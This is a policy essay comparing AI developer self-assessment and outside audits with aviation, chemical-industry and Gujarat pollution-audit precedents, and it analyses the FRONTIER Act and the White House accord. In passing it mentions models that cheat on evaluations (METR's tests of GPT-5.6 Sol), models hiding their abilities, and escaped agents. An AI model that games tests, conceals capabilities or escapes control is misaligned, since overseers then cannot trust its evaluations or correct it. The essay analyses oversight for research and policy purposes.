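Boeing's representatives and an AI developer's safety staff both work for the company whose product they judge, while that company races a competitor, and both see test results that outsiders do not. OpenAI argued that an ambiguous rule did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and Boeing described MCAS as part of an older system. In both cases, a classification determined how much work the company had to do. Boeing hid a good deal, but there is no evidence that OpenAI hid anything in the GPT-5.3-Codex case.

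Boeing was subject to more outside control than Tern's developer. The government wrote the standards, issued the certificate and could ground the aircraft, and the representatives had a formal duty to the FAA. Defenders of self-assessment can fairly say that the 737 MAX is also a failure of government oversight, since FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. That failure is a reason not to trust any regulator blindly, but it does not make the developer's own assurances more reliable.

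The aviation failure was also easier to learn from. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and found the same faulty behaviour in both crashes, and regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second. If an attacker used Tern to help make a pathogen, investigators might never find out which model had helped.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something closer to the voluntary side of AI safety. Several accidents, above all the one at Bhopal, had damaged its reputation, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

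In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices for things such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required procedures but didn't set the results companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

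#### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

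The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the size of spill that a company has to report to the authorities. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in each year. A plant scored well if it emitted less than this and badly if it emitted more. They averaged these scores for each company, which let them compare a company that made industrial gases with one that made synthetic fibres, a much dirtier business.

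The companies that joined polluted more than others of their kind, though they may simply have joined because they had the most to learn from the programme. But members did not then improve faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company or plant only with its own earlier record, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the firmer conclusion is that they found no benefit from membership.

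The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their previous rate, possibly because the programme drew public attention to non-members and relieved the pressure on members.

The findings warrant caution, partly because members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The models explained only a small part of the variation between companies, and emissions don't measure progress on the programme's other aims, such as preparing for accidents. The study also could not separate companies that joined in bad faith from those that sincerely believed new procedures were enough, though people living near a plant would not have seen a difference.

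The association later made the programme stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal government report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

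#### Chemical plants, reactors and AI

Safety frameworks share the main weakness of the original Responsible Care programme. Companies set their own targets, judge their own progress, and gain respectability by joining even if they change nothing. The White House accord is closer to Responsible Care than SB 53 is because it carries no penalties, although it does provide for an outside auditor.

An important difference is that there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so anyone can watch them, whereas a trade association with 180 members has trouble noticing which ones are doing nothing. In this respect AI developers are more like the operators of American nuclear power stations. King and Lenox cite those operators' own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as a success, in contrast to Responsible Care. The institute had a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory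 Commission. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited economic competition between the operators, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. AI developers have no regulator with that power and no such protection from competition.

The researchers could test Responsible Care only because federal law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI developers' unfinished tests, failed safeguards and escaped agents. If the accord made no difference to its members' behaviour, outsiders would have no similar way to show it.

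## Who checks the developer's certificate

An outside examiner could count a developer's unfinished tests and failed safeguards. But if the developer chooses and pays the examiner, the count may be too low. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat underreported pollution under this kind of arrangement, until an experiment changed how some of them got their work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

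Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. For many, a private firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, and reports to the state's pollution control board, which can fine or close the factory. The rules for auditors looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

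Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

Working with the board, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

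- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

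Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors. There, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many false readings were just inside the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have attracted more attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file a false reading of this kind. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under both systems, which some firms worked under at once. The old system had therefore led auditors to report dishonestly, even though they could report truthfully when they had an incentive to.

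The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the board punished most harshly, so better audits probably worked because a regulator was ready to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, re-checks do little if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the samples. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

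Measurement is the biggest obstacle to copying the experiment in AI. Two chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar results. But METR got very different results from the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, so a disagreement between two examiners would not necessarily show that anyone had lied.

### What an outsider can establish

Suppose Tern's developer certifies that it finished the biology trial, that the filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and that the risk of catastrophe is low. An outsider with the test logs can confirm the first claim and test the second by running her own attacks. She can only give another opinion on the third, but that opinion is useful because she gains nothing from an early launch.

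How much a reader can rely on an auditor's report depends on how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that audit reports can make this clear. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, she assumes less and examines the whole organization.

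Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. METR's tests of new models before release are probably close to this level. For the leading developers, Brundage and colleagues set Level 2 as the near-term goal. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company, including how it uses its models internally.

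Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the developer had deceived her about anything important. No current audit can do that, so a developer that tried to deceive its auditor might succeed even if she did her job well.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. If an auditor approved Tern's filters on Monday and the developer loosened them on Thursday, the approval would end on Thursday.

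### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September is the current American plan closest to Gujarat's old system. Each company is due to hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard. That goes further than checking whether the company followed its own framework.

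The accord does not settle how independent the auditor must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it specifies neither who is qualified to audit nor how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Two companies could then both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

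The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her firm would benefit if accreditation became the norm. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can check that the accord omits these definitions. But her interest is a reason to be more cautious about her remedy.

### The FRONTIER bill

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside examination, one for compliance and one for adequacy.

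#### The yearly compliance audit

A "large" developer is one that has trained a frontier model and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. As in Illinois, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result.

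This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year after a bad one. In Gujarat, an auditor could earn a reputation for leniency and attract more clients, even if no payment depended on a particular reading.

The auditor would also have to assess whether the developer has given senior staff both responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out. New York dropped its requirement to designate such people, and this part of the bill would partly restore it.

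#### Independent verification organizations

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. IVOs would be private bodies licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would report at least every six months, and a responsible officer of the IVO would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

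The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for softer wording before an official sees it. OpenAI, by contrast, could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. The IVO must also describe any important limit on its access. If it learns that an earlier finding of adequate protection is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a new report.

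The developer would still choose among licensed IVOs. The bill leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the department, which could add some of the protections that worked in Gujarat.

The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This is the bill's nearest equivalent to the colleges' visits, but those were random and frequent, whereas the department would have to decide to order each assessment. Random re-checks would need to be adapted, because an IVO might write only two reports a year about a developer. If the department re-checked a random fifth of reports, an IVO that filed two false ones would have a 36 percent chance (1 − 0.8²) of having at least one re-checked. If the department re-checked a random fifth of individual results, and a report contained ten false ones, the chance of re-checking at least one of them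 would be about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

| | Gujarat's new system | Accord's auditor | FRONTIER compliance auditor | FRONTIER IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Random assignment | The company | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Not specified | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer, under rules still to be written |
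| Who re-checks the work | Engineering colleges, at random | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Another assessment, if the government orders one |
| Access | Scheduled visits to take samples | Not specified | Records, staff and systems, with security limits | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with narrower limits |

The IVO would have better access than the Gujarat auditors, who visited on dates the factory knew in advance. But both parts of the bill are weaker than the experiment on selection, payment and re-checking.

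#### What counts as good enough

Under the bill's unusual test of adequacy, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Tern would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. On a literal reading, Tern would pass easily even without a $200 million filter that would remove most of the risk. The most useful models could therefore have the weakest safeguards, unless the department prevents this through its minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

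This test also requires the IVO to predict the benefits. Safety testers have no special expertise in this, and the developer's sales team has many optimistic figures.

#### Raising the alarm

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

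The bill protects less against a danger that is serious but not imminent. After an ordinary report, the developer must describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether the response is enough. The bill does not directly require the developer to adopt the recommendations, although regulations might. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early. Fathom is right, because without such tools a developer could receive several bad reports in a row and keep operating.

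#### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER bill has not passed Congress, and its sponsors are rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as outside audits, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, the new version would let state laws that are more protective remain in force. The sponsors had not published the new text by the end of November.

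A bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced. The House has been slow with AI bills in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for frontier safety rules in both parties, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since a Republican president would still have to sign it.

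### Anthropic's draft and two Californian bills

Anthropic has written its own federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft under which evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review developers and their models. Like an IVO, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

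The main difference is that under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary can issue an order that the developer can challenge afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an official with a political grudge, but it could cause delays in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, which would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Legislators should compare the draft with proposals from people who do not build the models, though neither fact makes it a bad draft.

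California considered two further approaches in its 2025–26 session. Under SB 813, state-approved private bodies would certify developers that volunteered. An early version offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection would encourage developers to seek certificates, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories did. AB 1405 would set up a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill became law in 2025, and any bill still pending when the session closed on 30 November 2026 has to be reintroduced.

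### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organizations and work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No law requires either company to keep its pledge.

Embedding evaluators at developers could solve much of the access problem. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI all year might get the deep access to internal systems that METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. She could also follow a safety incident as staff investigated it, instead of receiving a list of the incidents the company had found.

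An embedded evaluator may come to see things as the developer does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests, but in their own study the right incentives made auditors much more honest. An embedded evaluator would therefore be more credible if her employer's income did not depend on the developer, if she left after a year or two, and if she could report to a regulator without the developer's permission. Without that right to report, she might be able to tell the public less than an ordinary auditor could, even if she learned far more.

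### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also discussing an industry standards body. It could help auditors work out how to score a model that cheats, which they need to know even if they are honest and independent. Developers have much of the necessary expertise, and the signatories of the White House accord have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

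Writing a standard and checking compliance with it are separate jobs. A body that its members control has reason to set undemanding standards, such as the chemical industry's original Responsible Care codes.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the private non-profit that Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. Developers could contribute their knowledge, but they could not make the final decision on the standard for their own certificates.

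### Where the auditors would come from

There are not enough qualified auditors yet, so the FRONTIER bill gives very large developers a year to hire an IVO after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. IVOs could also subcontract specialized work, so one with good biologists could bring in another organization to examine computer security.

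The shortage is less severe than it sounds. Few companies have both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so the country would need several excellent teams rather than thousands of auditors. Existing firms can do some of the work. Desai reports that the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a combined examination of a company's controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. The examination covers ordinary commercial risks better than biological weapons, but the people who conduct it know how to examine records and document their findings.

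Many who call for more audits would gain from them. Staff at METR, Apollo Research, the product tester and certifier UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers in AI and tells readers to weigh the firm's interest in the idea. The people who know most about auditing are usually auditors, so some expertise will always come with an interest. Their evidence about what audits can detect is valuable, but they should not decide how many audits the law requires.

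### Depending on a few rich clients

A small market also makes auditors more dependent on each client. If an IVO has three clients of equal size, losing one costs it a third of its income. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

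The bill's penalties for bad IVOs might not offset this. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too, but that did not deter them when nobody re-measured the pollution. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few organizations would take the job if one mistake could cost them billions, but this protection makes regular re-checks more important.

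Paying IVOs from a central fund would help. The FRONTIER bill already makes large developers pay fees that fund a federal register, so Congress could add a charge for assessments and let the department choose the IVO. A developer could object to an IVO that had worked closely with a competitor, but it should not be able to veto every candidate. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

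### When an audit makes people less careful

A bad audit can do more harm than no audit. A hospital that reads a safety statement from Tern's developer will allow for some salesmanship. If an auditor has signed the same statement, the hospital may stop asking questions, even if the auditor only checked that the company had held its meetings. In Gujarat, the board at least knew that the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them.

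Clear reports reduce this danger. On the first page of Tern's audit, the auditor could give the assurance level and state that it confirmed the trial took place, attacked the filters for two weeks and did not examine whether the model hides its abilities. The developer's marketing department would probably still shorten this to "independently audited". SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could cover that phrase if it misled the public about what the auditor had checked.

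### Large companies and their smaller rivals

Audits take roughly the same staff time whether a developer is rich or poor, so they burden small companies more. Desai warns that very expensive assurance would shut out smaller firms and leave gaps in the market. The FRONTIER bill spares start-ups most of this burden because its audits apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion over three years.

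However, its tests create a different gap, because they cover only developers that exceed both the spending threshold and the revenue threshold. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold almost nothing would need neither an auditor nor an IVO, although its model might be the most capable in the world. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A better rule would require an adequacy assessment of any developer whose model reached a dangerous level of capability, with a public fund paying for developers that could not afford one.
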